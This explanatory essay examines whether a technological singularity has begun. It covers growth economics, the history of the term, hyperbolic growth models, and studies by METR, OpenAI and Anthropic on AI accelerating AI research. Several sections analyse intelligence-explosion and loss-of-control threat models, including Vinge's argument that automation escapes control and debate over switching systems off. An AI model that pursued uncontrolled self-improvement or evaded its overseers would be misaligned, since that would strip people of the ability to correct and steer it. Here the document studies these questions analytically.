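This is a ceiling if people go on buying the same mix of things. A house still needs its bricklayer, however cheap the architect's drawings become. But people would probably buy more of whatever had become free, and then the ceiling is higher. Economists describe this flexibility with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 for a fixed mix. Leaving machines and buildings aside, the general formula is

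output per hour = [0.60 + 0.40 × c^(1−σ)]^(−1/(1−σ))

where c is the cost of an AI-performed task as a fraction of what it cost before. Korinek and colleagues assume that σ is 0.5. The table gives the factor by which output per hour rises for both values.

| Cost of tasks done by AI | Fixed mix (σ = 0) | Some substitution (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 36% | 1.17 | 1.18 |
| Falls by 50% | 1.25 | 1.28 |
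| Falls by 90% | 1.56 | 1.89 |
| Falls to zero | 1.67 | 2.78 |

The first row uses the saving of 0.45 from the example above, which is near the upper end of what field trials and leading firms suggest today. At that saving, if AI did 40% of the economy's work, output per hour would be less than a fifth higher. How much cheaper AI makes each task therefore matters about as much as how many tasks it does, and Altman's remark covers only the number of tasks.

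Even the higher figures are one-time increases in the level of output. Spread over ten years, a factor of 1.67 adds about 5% a year to growth, and 2.78 adds nearly 11%. Either would be a very large addition in a rich country, where 2% growth is normal, but the extra growth would end once the share stopped rising at 40%. The 15% growth rate in the extreme scenario for 2030 also depends on a rising share. AI does only 30% of tasks by then, but the share is climbing very fast and investors are building new capital to go with it.

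In that scenario, nearly the whole increase in GDP goes to the owners of capital, and total labour income is about what it would have been without AI. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would have been, while wages in all other occupations are 34% higher because the work AI can't do has become relatively scarce.

If the mix of tasks stays fixed, output per hour rises tenfold only when AI does 90% of the work at no cost, and a hundredfold only when it does 99%. Increasing AI's share from 40% to 50% raises the maximum output per hour from 1.67 to 2 times its original level, while increasing it from 89% to 99% raises the maximum from 9 to 100 times. Explosive growth would require AI to take over nearly all tasks, including the physical work these estimates leave out, or to keep speeding up the discovery of new technology.

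## What "singularity" means

People have used "singularity" to mean several things, including explosive growth, a limit on what anyone can foresee, the first machine more intelligent than every person, and a union of human brains with computers. The claim that the singularity has begun could therefore be true in one sense and false in the others.

### How the word got its meanings

The earliest known use of the term describes technological progress and doesn't mention intelligent machines. After the mathematician and computing pioneer John von Neumann died in February 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote an obituary, which was published the following year. In the typescript, Ulam (1957) recalled a conversation about how ever faster technological progress seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Von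 Neumann's 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?* suggests what he may have had in mind. It argues that the accelerating industrial revolution had always relied on expanding into new territory to stay safe, and that it was running out of territory.

Both men would have known that "essential singularity" is a technical term. Near such a point, a mathematical function swings so wildly that it comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, rather than simply growing to infinity. If Ulam meant the phrase technically, the original image was closer to unpredictability than to unlimited growth, but one sentence of reported conversation isn't enough to tell whether he did.

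The idea of an ultraintelligent machine came from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He argued that such a machine could design better machines, and predicted that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Good thought that building the first one would require a better understanding of the human brain, and much of his paper concerns how brain cells might store meaning. Researchers built today's language models largely without that understanding. He also wrote that the machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it, a condition that people tend to forget.

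In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) applied von Neumann's word to Good's machine. He thought von Neumann had meant ordinary progress, whereas he saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the event. Such intelligence could come from computers, from networks that "wake up", from very close links between people and computers, or from biology. He reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future", because anything they extrapolated carefully soon became unknowable. He also distinguished a mind that is only faster than ours from one that is better, suggesting that a dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight.

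The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea and changed it considerably. *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), describes a period, not a point, in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil states that growth rates will remain finite and will look vertical only to people who have not enhanced their brains. Everyone else will keep up by merging with the technology. That merger is central to his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The publisher's summary describes people connecting their brains directly to AI by 2045 and adds, "This is the Singularity."

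In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense of the term, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, from a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He places Good's intelligence explosion between them as the core sense. In his version of the argument, AI reaches human level, then surpasses the most intelligent person, and then becomes as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each step should follow before too long unless there are "defeaters", such as a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention. The limits on self-improvement that Altman now wants would count as deliberate prevention.

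### Three schools that contradict each other

Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI who supports the intelligence explosion view, sorted the same literature into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the past did | Change follows smooth curves, so people can date future inventions fairly precisely |
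| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds better than ours will make the future far stranger than science fiction | Nobody can predict what a cleverer mind will do, so that future is completely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion (Good) | Cleverer minds can make themselves cleverer still | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, so progress races ahead until it meets physical limits |

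The core claims support each other, but the strong claims conflict. Someone who extends a smooth curve to 2099 is predicting what a world full of superhuman minds will be like, and the event horizon view rules out such predictions. They are also assuming that those minds won't speed up the curve, which contradicts the intelligence explosion view. Kurzweil explicitly disagrees with Vinge. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he wrote that he had once found it difficult to look past the event horizon, but had come to think that people can say meaningful things about life beyond it.

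The strong event horizon claim is the least convincing of the three. Yudkowsky illustrates it with chess, where predicting Deep Blue's next move would take a player as good as Deep Blue. But a much worse player can predict that Deep Blue will win, which for most purposes matters more than the individual moves.

Altman drew on two of the schools in one conversation in December. He found it hard to have strong intuitions about models much smarter than people, and could not say whether they would produce a hundred or a thousand years' worth of progress. Stanciuc reports that Altman also said the order of the coming inventions would probably be very unpredictable, but "the trend seems certain at this point". These positions are consistent if he holds only the schools' core claims. Hassabis's "era that we're in" fits none of the schools, because it names a period without making a claim about how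 it works. Yudkowsky rejected such definitions because he thought an interesting thesis needs premises and a conclusion.

### Growth with a special point and growth without one

Mathematics gives the strict sense a precise meaning. Let x be some measure of capability and x′ the speed at which it rises. If the speed is proportional to the level, then

x′ = kx, which gives x = x₀ × e^(kt)

Here x₀ is the starting level, t is time and k sets the growth rate. This is exponential growth, so x takes the same time to double from 1 to 2 as from 1,000 to 2,000, and points on the curve differ only in height.

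Now suppose that the speed rises slightly more than in proportion to the level:

x′ = kx^(1+ε), with ε above zero

This is hyperbolic growth, and it does have a special point. The curve becomes infinite at

t = 1 ÷ (ε × k × x₀^ε)

With x₀ = 1, k = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, that happens in year 10.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 4 |
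| 7 | 4.1 | 11 |
| 9 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 9.9 | 7.2 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 7.4 | infinite |

The doubling times explain how a quantity can become infinite in ten years. On the exponential curve, every doubling takes about three and a half years. On the hyperbolic curve, the first takes 2.9 years, the second 2.1 and the third 1.5, each about 71% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into ten years, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version by Yudkowsky, equivalent to the same equation with ε = 1, in which computers design faster computers. Their speed doubles after two years, then after one year, then after six months, and so on, and these times add up to four years.

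The two curves are hard to tell apart early on. In the first two years they differ by less than 5%, which is smaller than the error in most measurements of AI. It is even harder because nobody knows k in advance. An exponential with k = 0.277 also reaches 4 in year 5, and before then it stays within 13% of the hyperbola. By year 9 it has reached only 12, while the hyperbola is at 100. The forecast date is also very sensitive to ε. If ε is 0.25 instead of 0.5, the singularity moves from year 10 to year 20, and if ε is 0.1 it moves to year 50.

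Where might an ε above zero come from? One answer, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces through the economics literature, starts with AI systems that do research as well as people. If x is the efficiency with which those systems use computers, doubling x doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run. Two things work against them. Twice as many researchers get less than twice as much done, because they duplicate each other's work, and good ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. With λ for the return on extra researchers (at most 1) and β for how quickly ideas get harder to find, the result is

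ε = λ − β

With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.4, for example, ε is 0.3 and growth is hyperbolic. With β at 0.9, ε is −0.2 and growth is slower than exponential. Ord points out that this describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, not of intelligence itself. He regards it as something like a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on raising intelligence.

Ord also points out that growth can be faster than exponential without having a singularity, contrary to a common assumption. If x′ = kx × ln x, the growth rate keeps rising, but only with the logarithm of x. The result is a double exponential, which overtakes every exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time. Kurzweil has long described progress in computing as "double exponential". Taken literally, his curve, the best known in the singularity literature, has no mathematical singularity, and he acknowledges this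 when he writes that growth rates will remain finite.

### Why a real curve would bend

*Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in *Science* by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, made the famous hyperbolic forecast that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date passed three weeks before Altman's December podcast. The exact day was mostly a joke, but the equation behind it fitted the data well. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, explains that the three used 24 estimates of past population, the latest from 1958, and found that the parameter ε was about 1. In 1994, roughly halfway to the predicted date, the real population was slightly higher than the equation predicted.

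On a curve with ε = 1, the population would have tripled between 1994 and 2016, to about 17 billion, but it only reached about 7.5 billion. On the predicted doomsday, about 8.3 billion people were alive. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted a later singularity, in 2052 give or take ten years, but noted that the growth rate had already peaked in 1970. Growth had been slowing for more than 20 years by Willms's halfway point, though the total still looked on course. People would have noticed the slowdown sooner if they had watched the growth rate instead of the total.

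AI would run into limits of its own. Chalmers mentions relativity, quantum mechanics and finite energy, any of which rules out infinite speed. If each doubling of x needed twice the power, energy alone would stop the growth in the table's example fairly soon. Sunlight brings the Earth nearly 10,000 times as much power as civilisation uses, which is enough for only about 13 doublings. More efficient chips would allow further doublings, but their efficiency has physical limits too.

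Ord thinks a more important limit is the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to its successor. In the hyperbolic example, the twentieth doubling takes a day and a half, and the thirtieth just over an hour. If training and testing a new system always takes at least a month, at most 120 generations fit into ten years, and 120 finite improvements give a finite result. So the curve can become vertical only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. It might get close to zero for software changes, but it won't for improvements that require building chip factories and power stations.

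Hyperbolic models can still be useful. Ord argues that such a curve could fit real progress closely for a while and then flatten into an S shape. Because the hyperbola climbs so steeply near the end, a model that fails a few weeks before its singularity could still have been right about an enormous rise in capability. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, a 2024 paper on hyperbolic patterns in evolution and history, reports that some researchers take a predicted singularity date as a sign that growth is unsustainable, while others take it as a sign that a transition is coming. The paper also gives an example that should make both groups cautious. One model put a singularity in income per person at 2005, close to the financial crisis of 2008, but the match was essentially a coincidence.

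*Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* suggests that the hyperbolic growth of population may have turned into growth in human potential, which would rescue the failed forecast. That may be true, but if a model's supporters can switch to a new quantity whenever growth in the old one slows, no data can ever count against the model.

### Five conditions, checked in December 2026

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) prefers the mathematical definition because it is the least ambiguous. It is the least ambiguous, but nothing physical can satisfy it, so by that definition a singularity can never occur. The other definitions can be checked if each is paired with an observation that would show it had been met.

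| Condition | Observation that would show it | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction has failed (Vinge) | Careful forecasts a year ahead do no better than crude guesses | Not met, despite large surprises in mathematics |
| AI improves itself without people (Good, Chalmers) | AI systems produce better successors, and people neither set the goals nor check the results | Not met |
| AI exceeds everyone at everything (Good) | Nobody can find an intellectual task at which some person still does better | Not met |
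| Growth is faster than exponential (strict sense, relaxed) | The growth rate itself keeps rising, on a scale with meaningful units | Unsettled |
| People have merged with machines (Kurzweil) | Many people think with AI connected directly to their brains | Not met |

**Prediction.** AI repeatedly surprised experts in 2026, especially in mathematics. But the experts mostly erred by being too cautious, and forecasters can correct for a consistent bias. The length of software tasks AI can complete has grown at a fairly steady exponential rate since 2019, and unemployment has changed about as little as economists expected. Altman's own proposal also depends on prediction still working. According to Sanders, he wants to limit AI's intelligence so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future".

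A better measure might be how far ahead people can predict. Altman said he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029, which puts his horizon at about three years. Earlier forecasters couldn't see ten years ahead either, so his short horizon isn't alarming in itself. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build his machine in the twentieth century. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and we don't yet know whether he was right.

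**Self-improvement.** AI already does much of the work of improving AI, but people still choose the research goals and check the results. This is a weaker condition than AI improving itself without people.

Good's definition requires a machine to exceed everyone, but only at intellectual activities, so a robot's clumsiness doesn't count against it. Failures at intellectual work do count, and there are plenty of them, including most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index when evaluators last graded them in mid-2026. Newer models would probably do better, but they would have to do a lot better to meet Good's definition. Chalmers' definition of superintelligence, with its mouse comparison, sets an even higher bar.

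**Faster growth** is the hardest condition to judge, because the answer depends on the scale. Suppose models score 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive years. That is exponential growth, but on a base-2 logarithmic scale the same models score 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is a straight line. A claim about growth therefore needs a scale on which doubling means something, as it does for hours or dollars, and nobody has one for intelligence. Text prediction, as measured by OpenAI, did start improving much faster in February 2026. But one jump from a slower steady pace to a faster one is not hyperbolic growth, which would require the pace to keep rising. A few more years of data on several measures would help.

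GDP may not help much in settling the dispute. Sanders reports Altman's view that AI will make society far richer while GDP "may go down", because so many things will become cheap. He could be right, since GDP has always been a poor measure of things people get for free. But his view also means that a fall in GDP, which would otherwise be the most obvious evidence against his prediction, could not show that he was wrong.

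"Singularity" can mean a **merger** of humans with machines. Publishers Weekly's review of Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, quotes his forecast of brain–computer interfaces that extend the cortex with "layers of virtual neurons". Brain implants have so far helped a small number of paralysed people to control computers, which is a long way from what he described. A looser reading would count anyone who works all day with an AI assistant. But Kurzweil was already calling ours a "human-machine civilization" in 2001, so on that reading the merger took place before he predicted it.

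Chalmers' loose sense of "singularity" does fit the present, because technological change is speeding up and its consequences are hard to foresee. But people could have said the same at most times since the steam engine, and Ulam did say it in 1957.

### The critics

Marcus went through the definitions in a similar way in the summer of 2026 and rejected every one. He wrote before the autumn's proofs, but they don't support any of the claims he rejected, since a machine can prove the Riemann hypothesis without merging with humans or surpassing every expert at everything. Marcus doubts that there will ever be "a single magic moment" that later generations call the singularity. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that AI has advanced much further on some than on others.

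Marcus's argument about control is weaker. He argues that people can still shut AI systems off if they want to, and that greed is the main reason they don't. The first part is true of any particular data centre, but Vinge had answered the general point in 1993. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. A technology can be beyond control in that sense even if every machine has an off switch. Neither Marcus nor Vinge can claim to be right until governments have seriously tried to agree on limits.

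Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, apply two tests that they attribute to Vinge. The machine must repeatedly improve itself and must surpass human intelligence. They find that current systems do neither. A model does not change after training and holds no goals between prompts, and every improvement still happens inside a process that people started. They say the break-in at Hugging Face sounded like an awakening because of "anthropomorphic seduction", the tendency to see a mind in anything that talks like us.

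Most of that is accurate as a description of July 2026, but it shows less about the future than it seems to. Whether people started the process is a weak test, because a person could press a button and play no part in the next fifty generations of systems. The second argument is that human and machine intelligence don't share a common scale. Chalmers partly anticipated this when he admitted that his reasoning assumes intelligence can be compared between systems. Without that assumption, "surpasses human intelligence" has to be replaced by a list of particular abilities. The idea of a feedback loop would still hold, since it doesn't depend on a common scale.

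Crowcroft accepts that AI is slowly taking over the work of improving AI, but denies that this is new. "Using tools to make better tools", he told Live Science, is as old as flint, and in computing as old as the compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the existence of such a loop as proof of a singularity. But a singularity also requires each round of improvement to take less time than the last. Better flint tools didn't speed up the next improvement enough for a toolmaker to notice in one lifetime, and examples of old tools can't show whether AI's rounds of improvement are getting shorter.

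Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, objects that from anywhere on an exponential curve, things look "impossibly steep in front of you and irrelevantly flat behind you", as he told Live Science. The feeling of having reached a turning point is therefore no evidence of one. On a graph with a linear scale, the last three doublings of a quantity that keeps doubling fill seven-eighths of the height, wherever the graph stops. Kurzweil's "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, is therefore a product of the graph's scale. Someone who drew the same graph ten doublings later would find the knee ten doublings further along.

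Seth's point applies only to exponential growth. Hyperbolic growth does have a special point, and someone approaching it would be right to feel that something unusual was happening. The difference is that doubling times get shorter in hyperbolic growth and stay constant in exponential growth. Seth also thinks that people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. The population curve suggests he may be right, since its growth rate had been falling for decades while the total still seemed to be on schedule.

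### A transition without a first day

Altman's 2025 essay answers much of this by saying that the singularity "happens bit by bit". If so, nobody should expect a moment when everything changes, and the absence of one proves nothing. The mathematics of exponential growth supports this view, since a curve with no special point can still change a society enormously. Recent experience supports it too, because hardly anyone noticed when a language model met the condition that Turing had set in 1950. Altman's event horizon metaphor is also better than it looks, because a traveller falling into a large enough black hole would feel nothing in particular on crossing the horizon.

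A change can also be real when its boundary is blurred. Historians disagree about when Britain's Industrial Revolution began, and no single year is the correct answer. But nobody thinks it had happened by 1700 or was still to come in 1900, and records of coal, cotton and steam engines show why. A gradual change can therefore be checked, as long as there are clear cases before and after it.

Altman has never said what the clear cases are. Sanders notes that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold, and his December interview didn't supply one. The claim that a gentle singularity has been under way since 2025 would fit an economy transformed by AI by 2030, but it would also fit slow, patchy progress, which could be called a gentler singularity. The claim therefore can't be shown false, and it doesn't help anyone predict which outcome is more likely.

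An event horizon is a point of no return, so the metaphor makes a claim that could be false, and that claim is awkward for Altman. If people passed the event horizon in June 2025, the limits he asked for in December 2026 have come too late. He seems to believe that limits can still work, which would mean people haven't passed it. He told his interviewers that the limits need not last forever, because people will get smarter.

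He could keep the gradual version but make it testable. For example, he could predict that by the end of 2028 AI companies will need only a tenth of the human research hours they now put into each new generation of models, and that new generations will arrive twice as fast. He could also commit to no longer calling it a singularity if neither happens.

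## Whether AI is speeding up its own improvement

The loop Altman described in 2025, in which AI helps build better AI, doesn't have to speed up. Each improvement adds to the research effort, but it also uses up an easy idea and leaves harder ones. Charles Jones published economists' standard model of these two opposing effects in 1995 to describe innovation in general. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI.

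### When the loop explodes

Let A be the level of AI technology, such as how much work a given set of chips can do, and let L be the research effort. The model is

A′ = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A′ is the speed at which A rises, and c is a constant. As in Ord's version, λ is the return on extra researchers and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.6, for example, twice as many researchers make progress only about 52% faster. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

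A′ ÷ A = c × L^λ ÷ A^β

If L stays the same, the growth rate falls as A rises, so a field needs ever more researchers to keep growing at the same rate. If AI does all the research and L therefore rises in proportion to A, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). Growth is then hyperbolic, meaning faster than exponential, only if λ is greater than β.

The table takes λ as 0.6 and assumes that the first doubling of A takes a year.

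| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| Sixth doubling | 6 months | 2 years |
| Eleventh doubling | 3 months | 4 years |

In the left-hand column, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. In the right-hand column, progress keeps slowing down even though AI does all of the research. So, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, machines that can design better machines wouldn't automatically lead to Good's intelligence explosion.

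Researchers can't observe λ and β directly, so they usually estimate the ratio r = λ ÷ β, which is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. An explosion requires r to be above 1.

### Limits from chips and from people

AI researchers would also need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose research effort depends equally on labour and on experiments, so that L in the model becomes L^0.5 × E^0.5, where E is the computing power for experiments. If E is fixed, the exponent on labour falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Because that is below 0.4, each doubling in the table's explosive case would instead take about 7% longer than the last.

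The effect of adding AI researchers depends on how well their labour can substitute for experiments. At one extreme, every idea needs a test of a fixed size and all the chips are busy, so extra researchers achieve nothing. At the other, better researchers learn what they need from a few small tests. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this question using data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, labour substitutes easily for computing power, which would allow AI to keep speeding up its own improvement. But if progress depends on experiments as large as the biggest training runs, a fixed supply of chips could stop it. A more recent overview, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), describes the same two possibilities and reports that nobody knows whether experiments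 have to grow with the models.

People can be a bottleneck too. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the simple model treats enough weak researchers as equal to a brilliant one. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which is how much research a chip can do on the tasks AI has mastered, from capability, which is the share of research tasks AI has mastered. Both have to improve fast enough. If AI becomes very efficient but can't do the last tenth of the tasks, progress is limited by how fast people can do them. If AI masters more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips are spread over more tasks, and each task gets less computing power.

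Even a real explosion might be short. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", which happen when AI improves only some parts of the process. Suppose training a model has two stages, each using half the computing power, and AI can speed up only one of them. Reducing that stage's computing needs to zero would double overall efficiency, and then progress would stop. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

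### Estimates of the returns

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether AI that did all AI research could keep improving itself through better software, without new chips. The answer depends partly on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress can accelerate if r is above 1. The best data they found, from the research institute Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition, put r at about 1.4. They concluded that a software explosion was a serious possibility. In a follow-up, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of progress into one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

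Figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected show how fragile any estimate of r is. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard falls to a third every year, so efficiency triples. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips 3.3-fold. Suppose that staff, growing 2.5-fold, account for a third of research effort and chips for the rest. In natural logarithms, effort then grows by

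⅓ × ln 2.5 + ⅔ × ln 3.3 ≈ 1.10 a year

Efficiency grows by ln 3, which is also 1.10, so r is almost exactly 1. But published estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for the whole process of making a model. The ends of that range would put r at 0.4 and 2.1, far below and far above the threshold of 1.

Tadepalli's results also fall near the threshold for an explosion. He estimates the return on efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The return on capability, which he derives from METR's time horizons, is 3.45, so efficiency is probably the tighter limit. An explosion happened in 49% of his simulations. It never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happened in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. His model leaves out computing power for experiments, so the true odds may be lower. The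 49% figure mostly reflects how little outsiders know about efficiency inside the companies.

Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculate that the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggest that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents were launched. Over ten points, that compounds to 2.4 times the productivity, but the loop would need 4.0 times. They describe this as a back-of-the-envelope figure, and they think the gain per point has been rising.

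### Thorstad's doubts and Nordhaus's tests

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that sustained, accelerating growth in machine intelligence is an extraordinary claim, and that its defenders haven't provided strong enough evidence for it. He expects ideas to get harder to find, bottlenecks to appear and physical limits to constrain growth. He adds that enormous increases in computing power have often produced modest gains in performance. Chess programs' ratings, for instance, rose steadily while the computing power behind them grew exponentially.

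Computer chips are a standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Keeping up the usual pace of improvement took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. But in the growth model, this example counts against Thorstad's argument. Research effort doubled a little over four times in that period, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, so r was close to 5. If chips had done their own research, in proportion to their transistors, their improvement would have been explosive even though ideas were getting much harder to find.

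Chips did no research, and doubling the transistors would not have doubled the ideas. Thorstad's point about modest gains has force here, because he questions whether L rises in proportion to A. Eth and Davidson have an answer, though only for efficiency. If software needs half the computing power, the same hardware can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher, whatever happens to chess ratings. Whether the extra copies achieve much depends on λ and on the bottlenecks, and Thorstad was right that this needs evidence and not just an argument. He is also arguing against growth that continues until machines are far beyond people, so a two-year spurt would not contradict his conclusion, but it could still overwhelm the people trying to manage it.

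*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), by the Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus, looks for signs of a singularity in economic statistics. If computing can replace other inputs, it should take over more of production as it gets cheaper. Productivity growth should then rise, capital should receive a growing share of income, and information technology should make up a growing share of capital. Most of his tests were negative, and the trends that did point towards a singularity were moving too slowly for one to be near.

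Updating Nordhaus's tests would give a split result. The stock of AI chips is growing far faster than any ordinary kind of capital. But the productivity gain from AI since 2024, estimated from the share of tasks it does, is below 0.4%, too small to show up in his test. That estimate is weak evidence about the AI companies themselves. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help with AI research, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. The narrow ones could improve rapidly for some time before national statistics changed, so Nordhaus's tests might give a late warning or none.

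### Timing programmers with and without AI

Randomised trials give the clearest evidence about cause and effect, and METR ran one in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. Before starting, they expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

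The trial shows that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed these participants down on this work. They had knowledge of their projects that the models lacked, and the projects had high standards, so the result does not apply to all programming or to all AI research. The trial's lasting lesson is that self-reports can be unreliable. When Anthropic used a staff survey in a risk report, METR (2026) replied in May that the survey provided little evidence, partly because earlier research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

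METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a repeat of the trial with newer tools, which had a different result. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, although the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took about 4% less. But as the tools improve, it gets harder to find developers who will work without them for comparison. Many developers kept certain tasks out of the experiment because they were unwilling to do them without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the real time saving was probably larger.

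The amount of code people produce is easy to count but hard to interpret. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, on standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone more than double what an individual researcher gets done, according to a summary in METR's *Notes*. The estimated productivity gain is smaller than the increase in code because when code takes less effort to write, people also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before.

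### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that agents' success rates on tasks given to them by the company's researchers generally rose between January and July. This was true at several levels of difficulty, which OpenAI judged by how long a person would probably need. The company also concluded that it now had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

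It is hard to work out from agents' success rate how much they speed up research. If agents finished half of a researcher's work unaided, and handing it over took no time, the researcher would work 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 times as fast. The real effect could be smaller, because people choose which tasks to hand over and have to check the results. It could also be larger, because an agent that fails to finish a task may still do most of it, and one researcher can direct many agents at once.

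Agents still needed a lot of human guidance. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents wrote. Yet by mid-August agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. One team that helped researchers with broken experiments stopped holding office hours because so many researchers now asked agents instead.

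These figures describe activity and don't measure whether the next model arrived sooner than it would have without AI. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown, so AI doesn't account for the whole increase. An AI classifier also labeled which tasks had succeeded. The company expects overall progress to increase more slowly than these numbers, because the work that agents can't do becomes a larger share of what is left.

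### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest anyone outside the companies has come to measuring AI's effect on its own improvement. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test results, training and staff. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

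METR concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but called this judgement very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up in the next year.

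Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks the result is more dramatic than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backwards from a doubling of overall progress to how much faster the researchers themselves must be working:

1. Capability grows through better software and through more training computing. If each had supplied half of the growth and only software sped up, software would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for two to three times.
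2. Better software comes from labour and from experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments doesn't change, labour has to rise by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas faster, so keeping up the new pace takes still more. Cotra's guess is about ten times.

She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The match offers limited reassurance, because developers in METR's 2025 study badly misjudged how AI affected their own speed.

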